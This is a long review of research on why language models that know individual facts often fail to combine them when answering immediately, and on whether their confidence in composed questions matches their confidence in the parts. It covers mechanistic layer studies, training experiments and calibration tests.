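The last row adds only a fact that Astra almost certainly knows, but having to use that fact cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%. Its confidence should therefore fall by about two-thirds between those two versions, but it would hardly change if Astra based it only on how sure it was of the facts.

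Each percentage comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, so it measures how reliably a model answers that question and doesn't show how the model would do on others of the same length. Subramani describes the study as unsystematic and gives no error bars. Based on all the prompts, Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and that Sol's was two or three.

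A larger set of tests points in the same direction. *Think Fast*, a paper published earlier in 2026, tested how difficult a task models can do without written reasoning. It measured difficulty by the time a person would need, and a model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes, with a margin of error from under a minute to about an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the paper predicted that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

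*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a rerun of the tests in September 2026. Astra's time horizon was probably 15–40 minutes, already well past the level predicted for 2028. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, which left too few hard tasks to show the limit of its ability. The testers therefore added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate for the short-answer tests from 2.5 hours to about 19 minutes.

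One of the tests, n-hop lookup, requires following a chain of lookups. GPT-5.5 got 63% of the questions right, while Astra got all of them right, including chains of ten. Astra scored much lower on the Einstein question, at 20%. The word "lookup" suggests that the prompt supplies the entries, as in Detkov and colleagues' easier condition. If so, Astra can follow long chains in a text but still has trouble with shorter ones that it must recall from memory.

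A model's time horizon also poorly predicts how well it answers composed questions. Astra often missed questions that Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could answer in less than two minutes, a small fraction of Astra's estimated horizon. A model that can immediately solve problems that take people half an hour may therefore still be unreliable on a question that looks like simple trivia.

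### What written reasoning adds

Writing out the reasoning removes most of the difficulty because it splits a question that combines facts into a series of simple ones. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment with invented couples, the same models that did no better than chance when they answered immediately scored well when they worked step by step. They had the knowledge they needed and could use it once they had written the spouse's name.

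The gains are smaller in some settings. Meng and colleagues looked at questions that Gemma got wrong despite answering both parts correctly. Telling it to "think step-by-step" fixed only some of these errors. The researchers then had the model answer the two simpler questions in turn and asked for the final answer with those results in view. The average score on these questions, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose from about 7% to 40%. Evidently, part of the model's difficulty was breaking the question into the right parts. Users can't easily copy this method, since someone has to split the question correctly first.

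In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, often failed to combine facts it knew unless it reasoned in writing first. With reasoning, it answered 96.8% of the composed questions correctly, and more than 95% at every length from two to four hops. It knew 99.7% of the single facts, so it must have combined them successfully about 98% of the time. When it answered immediately, it got less than 31% of two-hop questions right. Multiplying its chances of knowing the two facts would give about 99% confidence. If it reported that number, it would be overconfident by only a few points after reasoning in writing, but by more than 68 points when answering immediately.

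## Why can a model know every fact and still miss the answer?

A model that answers immediately has to look up the second fact after the first, within a fixed number of steps. It can know both facts and still fail because the result of the first lookup comes too late for the second lookup, or in a form the second lookup can't use.

### One question, layer by layer

Most current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. For each token in the prompt, the network keeps a list of numbers called a hidden state, which every layer updates. One part of each layer, attention, copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Another part, the MLP, works on each token separately and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Information only moves up the stack, so if a name first appears in the hidden state at layer 20, the model can't go back and use a fact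 about it stored in layer 5.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" through six open models with 32 to 80 layers. They found out what a hidden state represents using Patchscopes, which copies the state into another prompt. That prompt describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, then leaves a blank for one more item. If the model fills the blank with a description of John Lennon, the state probably represented him.

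When a model answers correctly, the hidden state for the word "Imagine" typically comes to represent Lennon in the early layers. In the middle layers, attention carries information about him to the last word, "is". Higher layers then retrieve his spouse, "Yoko Ono", at that position. The table gives the average layer at which each stage first appeared in Llama 3 8B, a 32-layer model. All the wrong answers are to questions for which the model answered both parts correctly.

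| Stage | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity readable at the end of the first hop | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Important information passes to the last word | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Correct answer readable at the last word | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When models answered wrongly, information tended to move to the last word of the prompt before they had worked out the bridge entity. If a model works out the bridge entity too late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact it needs next. But Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B worked out the bridge entity slightly earlier when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly.

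Biran and colleagues then tested the explanation by rerunning each prompt with a hidden state from a later layer copied into an earlier one, which let the model use the earlier layers a second time. For 32–66% of the questions that a model had missed, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 possible pairs of layers, and one success was enough to count, so some of these right answers may be luck. The method also doesn't identify in advance which pair to use.

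Writing out its reasoning gives the model the same second chance without any intervention, because a name it has written is fed back in at the first layer, so every layer can use it.

Later work has identified some of the units, called attention heads, that copy the bridge. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) looked for heads that matter when a model must infer the bridge but not when the prompt names it. One question, written in Korean, was about the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country. When the researchers applied Patchscopes to a hidden state from the layer containing one such head, the model produced the bridge, "Australia", in English.

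But models don't always follow the two steps in order. A model that did would have to find the bridge before the final answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that the final answer often became readable at the last word in the same layer where the bridge became readable at the end of the first hop, or in an earlier one.

### Answers that skip the bridge

Models seem to reach some correct answers without a bridge. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave models 18 kinds of two-step task, including facts, translation and arithmetic. Each prompt contained ten examples and then a new item to complete. In one task, the examples were film titles followed by their directors' years of birth, but the prompt never mentioned directors or births.

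They first confirmed that newer models still have a compositionality gap. On four of the tasks, the gap fell from 72% to 39% as Llama 3 grew from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and from 74% to 49% as OLMo 2, another open model, grew from 1 billion to 32 billion. The improvement slowed with size, and the gap didn't shrink between the 70-billion and 405-billion versions of Llama 3. Models that reason before answering did better. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

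Khandelwal and Pavlick then examined Llama 3 3B with the logit lens, a tool that shows what word a hidden state would produce if the model stopped at that layer. When the model had to give a word's opposite in Spanish, the English opposite appeared before the Spanish one. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the right year usually appeared with no readable sign of the director beforehand. About 82% of all the examples showed either a strong sign of the intermediate result or almost none.

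The direct route was more common on tasks where roughly the same shift in the model's internal space leads from every input to its answer. How closely a task fitted this pattern explained 65% of the variation between tasks in how strongly the intermediate result appeared. But the logit lens can miss information in a form that doesn't resemble an output word, so some of the "direct" answers may have used an intermediate result that it couldn't detect.

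If a model does go straight from *Jaws* to 1946, how well it knows the two separate facts may be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct.

### Facts that the later layers never learned to look up

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch to see how the failure develops. They invented 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities and trained the model on each fact individually. They also trained it on 273,600 two-hop questions, but built these from only 95% of the facts, so the model never had to use the other 5% in a two-hop question during training.

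They then asked new two-hop questions. The ordinary network learned to answer them if it had practised using the second fact in other two-hop questions, even if it had never practised with the first. If it hadn't practised with the second fact, it stayed near chance however long it trained.

| First fact practised in two-hop questions | Second fact practised in two-hop questions | Ordinary network | Looped network |
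|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect | 100% |
| No | Yes | Learned later in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to what the upper layers do during training. When the model learns a single fact, the lower layers find the answer by about layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the bridge becomes available only at about layer 5, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They have never learned to do that for a fact the model has seen only on its own.

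The looped network in the last column runs the prompt through the same four layers twice, so the layers that learned the single facts can also process the bridge. Looping fixed the problem less completely on text based on real facts from Wikidata, where accuracy in the two difficult cases was 79% and 66%. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) ran models through as many as ten loops and found that entities later in a chain became readable in later loops.

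Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit in ordinary English. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as each person's birthday, employer and friend, and trained small models on them from scratch. After further training on questions about single facts, a model correctly answered 97% of such questions about people whose facts its training data had never combined. When asked for the birthday of such a person's friend, it answered correctly about 1% of the time.

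The researchers tried nine ways of adding material about one group of people to the initial training. The best used several formats and included facts such as a friend's birthday both with and without the friend's name. It raised accuracy on new two-hop questions about this group to 76%. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1–2% under all nine methods. Material that always named the friend didn't help either group on its own, presumably because the model never had to work out who the friend was. Three-hop accuracy never exceeded 2% for either group.

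These two studies are consistent. Karmim and colleagues chose each person's friends and enemies from that person's own group, so a question about someone in the untrained group always had a second hop about another person in that group. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary network also failed in this case.

Both studies used small models (Karmim and colleagues' had at most 774 million weights), and neither shows that large models need the same practice for every fact. In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 8B sometimes succeeded when only one of the two facts was newly taught, perhaps because its original training had included contexts that required it to use the other fact.

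### Facts that a model can repeat but not use

A model may also learn a fact in a form it can't use in the next step. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), small transformers failed at two-hop reasoning because their training never taught them that an entity they gave as an answer was the same entity when it appeared in a question. Adding training examples in which the model repeated the entity helped restore this ability.

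*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) argues that fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model, causes the same kind of problem in larger models. Shi fine-tuned three open models, each with 7–8 billion weights, on false facts, such as that gelato comes from Portugal. The models could repeat the new facts 97–100% of the time, and they already knew the second fact needed for each question 86–91% of the time. But they answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 51–54% when the same chains used the original facts. For example, one model answered "Rome" instead of "Lisbon" when asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated.

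To explain this, Shi examined the hidden state for phrases such as "the country where gelato originated". In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the second lookup uses this state until about layer 24. Shi compared the state with those the model produces when it reads the new or old entity's name in a plain sentence. At layer 24, the state was closer to the new entity's on only 38% of questions, up from 23% before fine-tuning. The model had learned to say "Portugal", but the layers that find a country's capital were mostly still using a state closer to Italy's.

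Replacing that hidden state with the one for the new entity's name raised Qwen's accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions. This is good evidence that the second lookup works when it gets the right input. Shi then changed the fine-tuning to also move the phrase's hidden state closer to the name's. The three models then answered 62–71% of the two-hop questions correctly, without having been trained on any of them.

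The same problem may affect facts that a model learned in its original training. Shi used the new method to reteach Qwen facts it already knew, so the training added no information. Accuracy on two-hop questions whose parts the model could answer rose from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%. Shi tested only one model.

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou's *Back Attention* traced how predictions build up across layers and found that many failures arise after the bridge step, when the model extracts the attribute that the final relation specifies. For example, a model might identify Mozart's mother but fail to retrieve her spouse.

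### How late the skill develops

Combining facts also takes much more training than recalling them, even when the prompt supplies every fact. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on 1–2 trillion tokens, mainly to compare network designs, including "Canon layers", small additions that mix information between neighbouring tokens. In one test, the prompt gave three people's birth years and stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group.

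When a prompt stated the year directly, every model retrieved it at least 99% of the time. On the two-hop version, almost all of them stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing, with or without Canon layers. Only the 8-billion-weight transformers did better, at about 50%. After correcting for lucky guesses, they combined the facts successfully only about 25% of the time, and most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

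These models had no later training in reasoning or in following instructions. The largest current models are far past this stage: DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered all of Detkov and colleagues' two-hop questions correctly when the prompt contained the facts. But Allen-Zhu's results show that a model can spend a long period of training able to retrieve single facts almost perfectly but barely able to combine them.

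### Does a visible bridge mean that the answer is right?

Familiarity with the people and places in a question is therefore a poor basis for confidence. Karmim and colleagues' model knew 97% of the single facts about people in the untrained group. If it calculated its confidence in a two-hop answer by multiplying 0.97 by 0.97, it would be 94% confident in an answer that had about a 1% chance of being right.

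Working out the bridge entity completes the first hop, but it is a weak guide to whether the model will answer correctly. In Biran and colleagues' experiments, the bridge was readable at the end of the first hop almost as often when the model went on to fail as when it succeeded. For Llama 3 8B, the figure was 46% for both right and wrong answers. Across the six models, the bridge was readable at most 15 percentage points more often for right answers, and in one model it was readable slightly more often for wrong ones.

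In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) also checked for the bridge at the last word, and divided the failures into two groups. Suppose a model knows that Dostoyevsky was Russian and that Moscow is the capital of Russia, but can't name the capital of Dostoyevsky's country. The failure belongs to the first group if the model can answer the same question about another Russian, and to the second if it fails whenever it has to get from a person to Moscow by way of Russia. The table shows how often the bridge was readable in each group.

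| Model and position | Right answer | Wrong, but right for another starting point | Wrong for every starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, end of first hop | 63% | 75% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B, last word | 68% | 60% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, end of first hop | 71% | 74% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, last word | 53% | 64% | 19% |

When a model failed from every starting point, the bridge (the entity linking the two facts) rarely reached the last word. Copying the bridge there from the end of the first hop repaired many of these failures. When the model failed from one starting point but could answer from another, the bridge was usually already present. In those cases, it worked better to strengthen the bridge by copying a later hidden state into an earlier layer. Yao and colleagues conclude that the bridge can be present but too weak to trigger the second lookup.

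A missing bridge at the last word therefore suggests that the answer may be wrong, although the bridge was also missing from 32% of Llama's right answers and 47% of Qwen's. Finding the bridge there is little evidence that the answer is right, because it was present about as often in one group of failures as in the successes.

Khandelwal and Pavlick's results are similar. In Llama 3 3B, the strength of the intermediate result explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks. The intermediate result was clearer overall when the model answered correctly, but they attribute this mainly to an uneven mix of tasks, because on many individual tasks it was also strong when the model answered wrongly. A monitor that required a detectable intermediate result would also reject correct answers that a model had reached directly.

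Shi's measure is whether the model represents the bridge as the right entity in the layers where the second lookup uses it. Among models trained by methods that don't aim to produce this representation, accuracy was 36–45% when the bridge resembled the new entity in most of those layers, and 14–24% otherwise. If half of the questions fell into each group, with accuracies of 40% and 19%, this measure alone would predict correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.63. That is better than chance, but even in the more accurate group, 60% of answers would be wrong. Using the measure also requires knowing the correct bridge.

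Some wrong answers show where the model failed. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three small models on 20 two-hop questions. The models knew nearly all the single facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the questions correctly. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. In Shi's experiments, 25–56% of the errors after standard fine-tuning were of this kind.

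Yavuz also measured how strongly the models preferred the right answer over the bridge, and then altered small groups of neurons to make the models switch. When the preference was weak, altering either of two entirely separate sets of neurons could switch 13 of 15 answers, compared with 4 of 13 when it was strong. A weak preference may therefore mean the answer is fragile. But Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, and studied only questions the models had answered correctly, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a weak preference predicts mistakes.

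## Does confidence in a question agree with confidence in its parts?

A model's confidence in a question often disagrees with its confidence in the parts. In the most direct test so far, a model's confidence in two-hop questions, measured by how often its sampled answers agreed, differed from the product of its confidences in the two hops by about 26 percentage points on average. Sampling noise probably can't explain the whole difference, but the test doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident in the composed questions. The model's stated confidence was much closer to the product, but only because it reported near-certainty about almost everything.

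### A test on two-hop questions

Matta and colleagues ran the test on Qwen 30B, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers. They took two-hop questions from MuSiQue and drew 16 answers to each at a temperature of 0.5. They measured the model's confidence in the full question, in the correct answer to the first hop, and in the second hop when the prompt supplied that answer.

Suppose the model answers "1946" in 14 of 16 runs when asked for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. When asked about each part separately, it names Spielberg as the director in 12 of 16 runs and gives 1946 as his birth year in 12 of 16. Its confidence in the composed question is 0.875, but the product of its confidences in the two parts is 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.5625. The deviation from the product rule is the difference between these, about 0.31.

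This example also breaks a simpler rule, that confidence in the composed question should never exceed confidence in the second hop. The paper's name for this is entailment monotonicity; "the ceiling rule" is shorter. Supplying the director's name should only make the question easier, so confidence should rise or stay the same. Here it falls from 0.88 to 0.75. (The rule has legitimate exceptions, such as lucky guesses and memorised answers.)

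Qwen's confidence, measured by sampling agreement, broke the ceiling rule on 31.0% of questions. The table gives its average deviation from the product and two scores for how well each confidence measure predicts correct answers.

| | Sampling agreement | Token-probability confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deviation from the product | 0.257 | 0.268 | 0.060 |
| Calibration error | 0.251 | 0.700 | 0.778 |
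| AUROC | 0.825 | 0.596 | 0.559 |

The calibration errors and AUROCs come from SimpleQA, a set of one-hop factual questions. Sampling agreement was by far the best guide to whether Qwen answered these questions correctly, but these results don't measure how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones on composed questions.

### Why stated confidence looks consistent

In the first row of the table, stated confidence is the most coherent of the three measures because its values are saturated near 100%. If a model reports 100% for the composed question and for each hop, the product rule holds automatically, since 1.0 = 1.0 × 1.0. Matta and colleagues report a violation rate of only 4.9% for the ceiling rule under saturated confidence. The rate is low because no value can be much higher than another when all of them are close to 100%.

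An AUROC of 0.559, barely better than a coin toss, shows how little information is left.

They also added up Qwen's stated confidences in all the different answers it had given to the same one-hop question. Only one answer can be right, so the total should be 100%. It differed from 100% by about 500 percentage points on average, so Qwen must often have been nearly certain of several conflicting answers.

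Token-probability confidence also clustered near 0 and 1, but the model's confidence in the composed answer was often far from the product of its confidence in the parts. Clustering hides disagreement only if all the values are at the same end of the scale. If a model assigns "True" a probability near 1 for both parts and near 0 for the composed answer, the deviation is close to 1.

Saturation persists in newer models. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, for 960 probabilities with its reasoning turned off. It gave only eight different values, and 70% of its replies were either 5% or 95%. Confidence this coarse can't reflect the drop from 95% to 90% that the product rule requires when a model is 95% sure of each of two hops.

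### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Sixteen answers give only a rough measurement. If a model would give its main answer 80% of the time in the long run, that answer's share in a sample of sixteen has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 16), or 0.10, so a share of 70% or 90% would not be unusual.

Errors of this size can make a coherent model look incoherent. Costello and Watts (2014) made this argument in *Surprisingly Rational* to explain mistakes in human judgment. They propose that people estimate how likely something is by counting cases in memory, and sometimes misread a case. The underlying probabilities are consistent, but the estimates for "A" and for "A and B" each have their own random error, so the estimate for "A and B" is sometimes higher than the estimate for "A". This happens more often the closer the two probabilities are, and up to half the time when they are equal.

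Sampling agreement is also a count with random error, so the same argument applies. The table gives the chance that a perfectly coherent model would appear to break the ceiling rule if a researcher drew 16 answers to each question:

| Long-run confidence in the second hop | Long-run confidence in the composed question | Chance of an apparent violation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 41% |
| 80% | 72% | 23% |
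| 80% | 40% | under 1% |

An even mix of the first two cases would produce violations on 32% of questions, slightly more than the 31.0% that Matta and colleagues found. So noise alone could explain their violation rate if the model was fairly sure of the first hop in most of their questions. The rate would be much stronger evidence if they had counted only large violations, or had drawn a second set of answers to see which violations recurred.

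Noise is a less convincing explanation for the average deviation from the product. A coherent model that is 90% sure of the first hop and 80% sure of the second would show an average deviation of about 0.12 from noise alone. The most that noise would produce for any combination of confidences is about 0.14, well below the measured 0.257. But the noise would be larger on questions where Qwen often declined to answer or ran out of tokens, because Matta and colleagues discard those runs. With four usable answers per question instead of sixteen, the noise would roughly double.

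The paper argues that the violations aren't sampling noise, because inconsistency increased with more samples. But the inconsistency it tracked was the difference in confidence between rewordings of one question, which rose from 0.438 with 4 samples to 0.508 with 16, averaged over six models. The paper doesn't report the same check for the product rule or the ceiling rule.

### What else could produce a deviation?

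Wording alone changes sampling agreement. When Matta and colleagues asked Qwen for the same fact in two different ways, its confidence differed by 0.163 on average. Some of this difference is noise, because two sets of sixteen answers to the same question would differ by 0.14 on average if the long-run share of agreeing answers were 50%. A composed question uses different words from its parts, so sensitivity to wording probably adds to the deviation from the product of the parts' confidences.

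The temperature setting can also create deviations. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probability of each possible token and rescales the results to add up to one, which makes likely tokens even likelier. Suppose a model answers each question with one of two possible tokens. Its confidence is 70% in each hop and 49% in the composed answer, which is coherent because 49% is the product of the hops. Sampling at 0.5 would change these figures to 84%, 84% and 48%. The product of the hops would then be 71%, so the model would appear to deviate by 23 points. Qwen writes many tokens of reasoning before each answer, so the effect on its confidence is harder to predict.

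Matta and colleagues accept that a violation may come from the sampling method instead of the model's underlying confidence, but they argue that the numbers are unsafe to use as probabilities in either case. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to act on sampling agreement, but it doesn't settle whether the model's underlying confidence in composed questions is wrong.

A more serious problem is that both tests supply or score the correct bridge entity, even if the model would name a different one. Take a model that always names George Lucas as the director of *Jaws* and always answers 1944, Lucas's birth year. Its confidence in the composed question is 100%. Its confidence in Spielberg is zero, so the product is zero and the deviation is 1.0, the largest possible. If the model gives Spielberg's birth year as 1946 in only 12 of 16 runs, it also breaks the ceiling rule. The model is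 badly overconfident, but its beliefs are consistent, because it is sure of Lucas, sure of when he was born and less sure about Spielberg. A better test would multiply the model's confidence in its own first answer, here Lucas, by its confidence in his birth year.

It is also unclear which questions the tests compared. The main text describes the second hop with the correct first answer supplied. According to the appendix, both tests instead used pairs of the full question and the first hop alone. If the appendix is right, some of the violations may be reasonable, since a model can be unsure where Billy Giles died but confident about the currency used there.

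### Results for other models

Matta and colleagues repeated the tests on other models with up to 200 questions per task. They report violation rates for the ceiling rule in five models, from 14% for the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 to 40% for Llama 3 8B. The standard errors imply that only about 14 questions were usable for the smallest model and 35 to 40 for each of the others. The 14% would then be 2 violations in 14 questions, and the 40% would be 14 in 35. With so few questions, the true rates could be anywhere from 4% to 40% for Llama 3.2 and from 26% to 56% for Llama 3 8B, so we can't rank the models from these results.

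Together, the five models broke the rule on about 45 of 166 questions, or 27%. Their average deviations from the product ranged from 0.244 to 0.320. Qwen's results are therefore typical of this method, although the same noise and problem with wrong bridges affected every model.

The small samples also weaken two comparisons. A version of Llama 70B with extra training on human preferences deviated from the product 15% more than the original did, but the difference is only about one standard error. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut Llama 3 8B's deviation from 0.244 to 0.144. If the two runs were similarly noisy, the drop is about twice the standard error, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

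Matta and colleagues describe the improvement as a reduction in "multi-hop overconfidence", but an absolute deviation can't establish that because it doesn't show whether confidence was above or below the product. If the product is 0.64, confidence of 0.90 and confidence of 0.38 both give a deviation of 0.26. At 0.90, confidence rose when it should have fallen, while 0.38 might be exactly right for a model that often fails to combine facts it knows. Telling these cases apart would require the average confidence in the composed questions, the average product, and the model's accuracy.

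The study supports narrower conclusions than its headline figures suggest. A low deviation in stated confidence isn't evidence of coherence, because confidence that stays near its maximum on every question produces a low deviation automatically. Multiplying the sampling agreement on a question's parts doesn't reliably predict the agreement on the composed question, and random error is probably not the only reason. The study doesn't establish that confidence fails to fall when a question combines facts.

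### Tests that measure noise and direction

Two studies from September 2026 address some of these weaknesses. Both gave classification tasks to Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers with probabilities instead of text. The tasks test whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent with each other, though they don't require the model to recall and combine facts.

Li and colleagues used 160 items with three possible labels each. In one task, the model had to decide whether a passage proved a statement, contradicted it or left it open. They asked Jev every question twice so they could calculate how incoherent it would look from random variation alone.

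Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 100%, but their sum was off by 6.4 percentage points on average, about five times the 1.3 points expected from random variation. Most of this error was in the same direction. When Jev was asked about each of the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 114% on average, so it tended to give each label too high a probability.

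They also tested a version of the ceiling rule. A passage that contradicts a statement doesn't prove it, so "contradicts" should never be more probable than "doesn't prove". Jev broke this kind of rule by more than 5 points in 8.4% of checks, and token-probability confidence from Qwen3.8-27B did so in 14.5%. The 5-point threshold excludes many violations that noise could cause, and both rates are well below 31%.

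The direction of the error depended on the measure as well as the model. Qwen's token probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 74% on average, while its stated probabilities added up to 105%. A researcher could conclude from the token probabilities alone that Qwen was too reluctant to say yes, or from the stated probabilities alone that it was slightly too willing.

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested whether models' probabilities follow the product rule, using 2,500 examples from three datasets. One dataset, CLINC150, sorts requests such as "can you help me pay my electricity bill" into 150 specific purposes within ten broad categories. The probability of a specific purpose should equal the probability of its category multiplied by the probability of the purpose given that category. Joy asked Jev and a small open model called Laya for each of these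 three probabilities separately, and compared the two models.

The direct probability and the product for the correct label differed by an average of 0.21 to 0.31 in Jev and 0.22 to 0.30 in Laya. These differences are close to Matta and colleagues' 0.257, even though neither model's confidence came from counting a few sampled answers. When Joy repeated identical requests to Jev, only about 2–4% of the probability moved between labels on average, so random variation explains little of the difference in Jev.

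Laya's results are harder to interpret because the options appeared in a different order in each question, and changing only the order moved 45–55% of its probability to different labels. Much of its disagreement may come from these differences in order.

Joy also reports that Jev gave the correct label 14 to 28 points more probability when asked directly than the product implied, while Laya gave it about 10 points less. Jev got 91% of the CLINC150 requests right when asked directly and 68% when it went through the categories. Laya did better with the categories, improving from 23% to 44%.

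A model can break the product rule and still answer correctly, as in the electricity bill example. Jev was 100% confident in the correct purpose, paying a bill. But when asked for the broad category, it favoured "utility" and gave 0% to "banking", the dataset's category for bill payments, so the product was zero. The same can happen with a composed question if a model misunderstands one part when asked about it alone. A deviation from the product shows that at least one of the confidences is wrong or that the model interpreted the questions inconsistently. It doesn't show which confidence to trust.

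### Does a visible "and" help?

The ceiling rule also applies to ordinary statements joined by "and". A student can't be more likely to pass an exam and win a prize than to pass the exam. Psychologists call violations of this rule the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1983, people read about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. In some versions, more than 80% of them judged Linda more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

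Early chatbots also made incoherent judgments about explicit combinations of events. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as a day in England being rainy, cold, both or either. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). That sum averaged near zero but others didn't, the same pattern researchers had found in people. Larger models' sums were closer to zero, though no model was fully coherent.

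More recent models seem to follow the ceiling rule well when the "and" is explicit. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five models in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke the rule, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. The highest rate in any of the ten languages tested was 15%, for Haiku in Chinese. The breakdown by language rests on ten sets of questions, so one or two violations may account for each nonzero rate in English. Even a model with no violations in 20 comparisons could have a true rate of up to about 14%.

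Comparing these rates with 31% suggests that models break the rule mainly when the conjunction is hidden inside a question rather than stated with an "and". A person asked about "the director's birth year" may likewise not notice that the answer depends on two facts. But Cho and Koshiyama measured confidence by asking for stated probabilities, while the 31% comes from sampling agreement. Matta and colleagues' figure of 4.9% for saturated confidence on hidden conjunctions falls within the same 0–10% range. The difference between 31% and 0–10% may therefore come more from noise and saturation than from the wording.

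Another result from *OptimismBench* gives the idea some support. The paper gave models a series of scenarios with steadily stronger evidence for or against an outcome, so the probability should have moved in one direction. Models that almost never broke the rule for "and" gave probabilities that moved the wrong way in 27–47% of these comparisons. No single word in the prompt signals how one scenario relates to the next. However, neighbouring scenarios probably deserve similar probabilities, and random variation causes the most reversals when probabilities are close.

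Even when the "and" is visible, a model can favor a combined statement over one of its parts. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, had Jev choose between two statements: that a person has a certain job, or that the person has that job and belongs to an activist group. Jev correctly chose the job alone in all 500 responses to the original wording of the classic puzzle. With an edited version, it chose the combined statement in all 500 responses and gave it a probability of 97–98%.

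Random errors can't explain why Jev chose the wrong statement every time. If the two statements were equally probable, random errors would lead it to choose the wrong one about half the time. Jev may have learned the answer to the famous puzzle without learning the rule behind it, although the experiment doesn't prove that. All 500 responses are to the same puzzle, with the answers listed in two orders, so they show how consistently Jev fails on that puzzle, not how often it fails in general.

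Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more scenarios. Jev broke the rule in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine, and in two others its accuracy went from 0% to 100% depending on which statement came first. Jev is designed for quick decisions without written reasoning, so these results don't overturn the low rates in *OptimismBench*, but they show that success on a few familiar problems is weak evidence that a model applies the rule everywhere.

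None of these studies tests the same facts both as an explicit conjunction and as a composed question. In a direct test, researchers would ask a model how likely it is that "Spielberg directed *Jaws* and was born in 1946", and separately measure its confidence when it answers "1946" to "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" They would repeat every question to measure noise, use the model's own bridge entity (the director it names), and report which confidence was higher. If the composed question received more confidence than its parts but the explicit conjunction did not, the likely cause would be that the composed question hides the conjunction.

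## Does confidence fall as fast as accuracy when steps are added?

Confidence probably falls more slowly than accuracy as steps are added, unless training has targeted confidence, but nobody seems to have published the most direct test on current models. That test would ask a model questions that take one, two, three and four steps to answer from memory, and report its average confidence and accuracy at each length. The closest studies let models search for documents or put the premises in the prompt. Models also lower their confidence too little on hard questions that don't require combining facts, so combining facts may have little to do with any similar failure on longer questions.

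### The ratio of falls

A simple measure is the fall in average confidence divided by the fall in accuracy:

ratio of falls = (fall in average confidence) / (fall in accuracy)

Suppose a model gets 95% of one-hop questions right but 50% of two-hop questions, while its average confidence falls from 97% to 90%. Accuracy falls by 45 points and confidence by 7, so the ratio of the confidence drop to the accuracy drop is 7/45, or about 0.16. A ratio of 1 would mean confidence fell as much as accuracy. The model's overconfidence grows from 2 points to 40.

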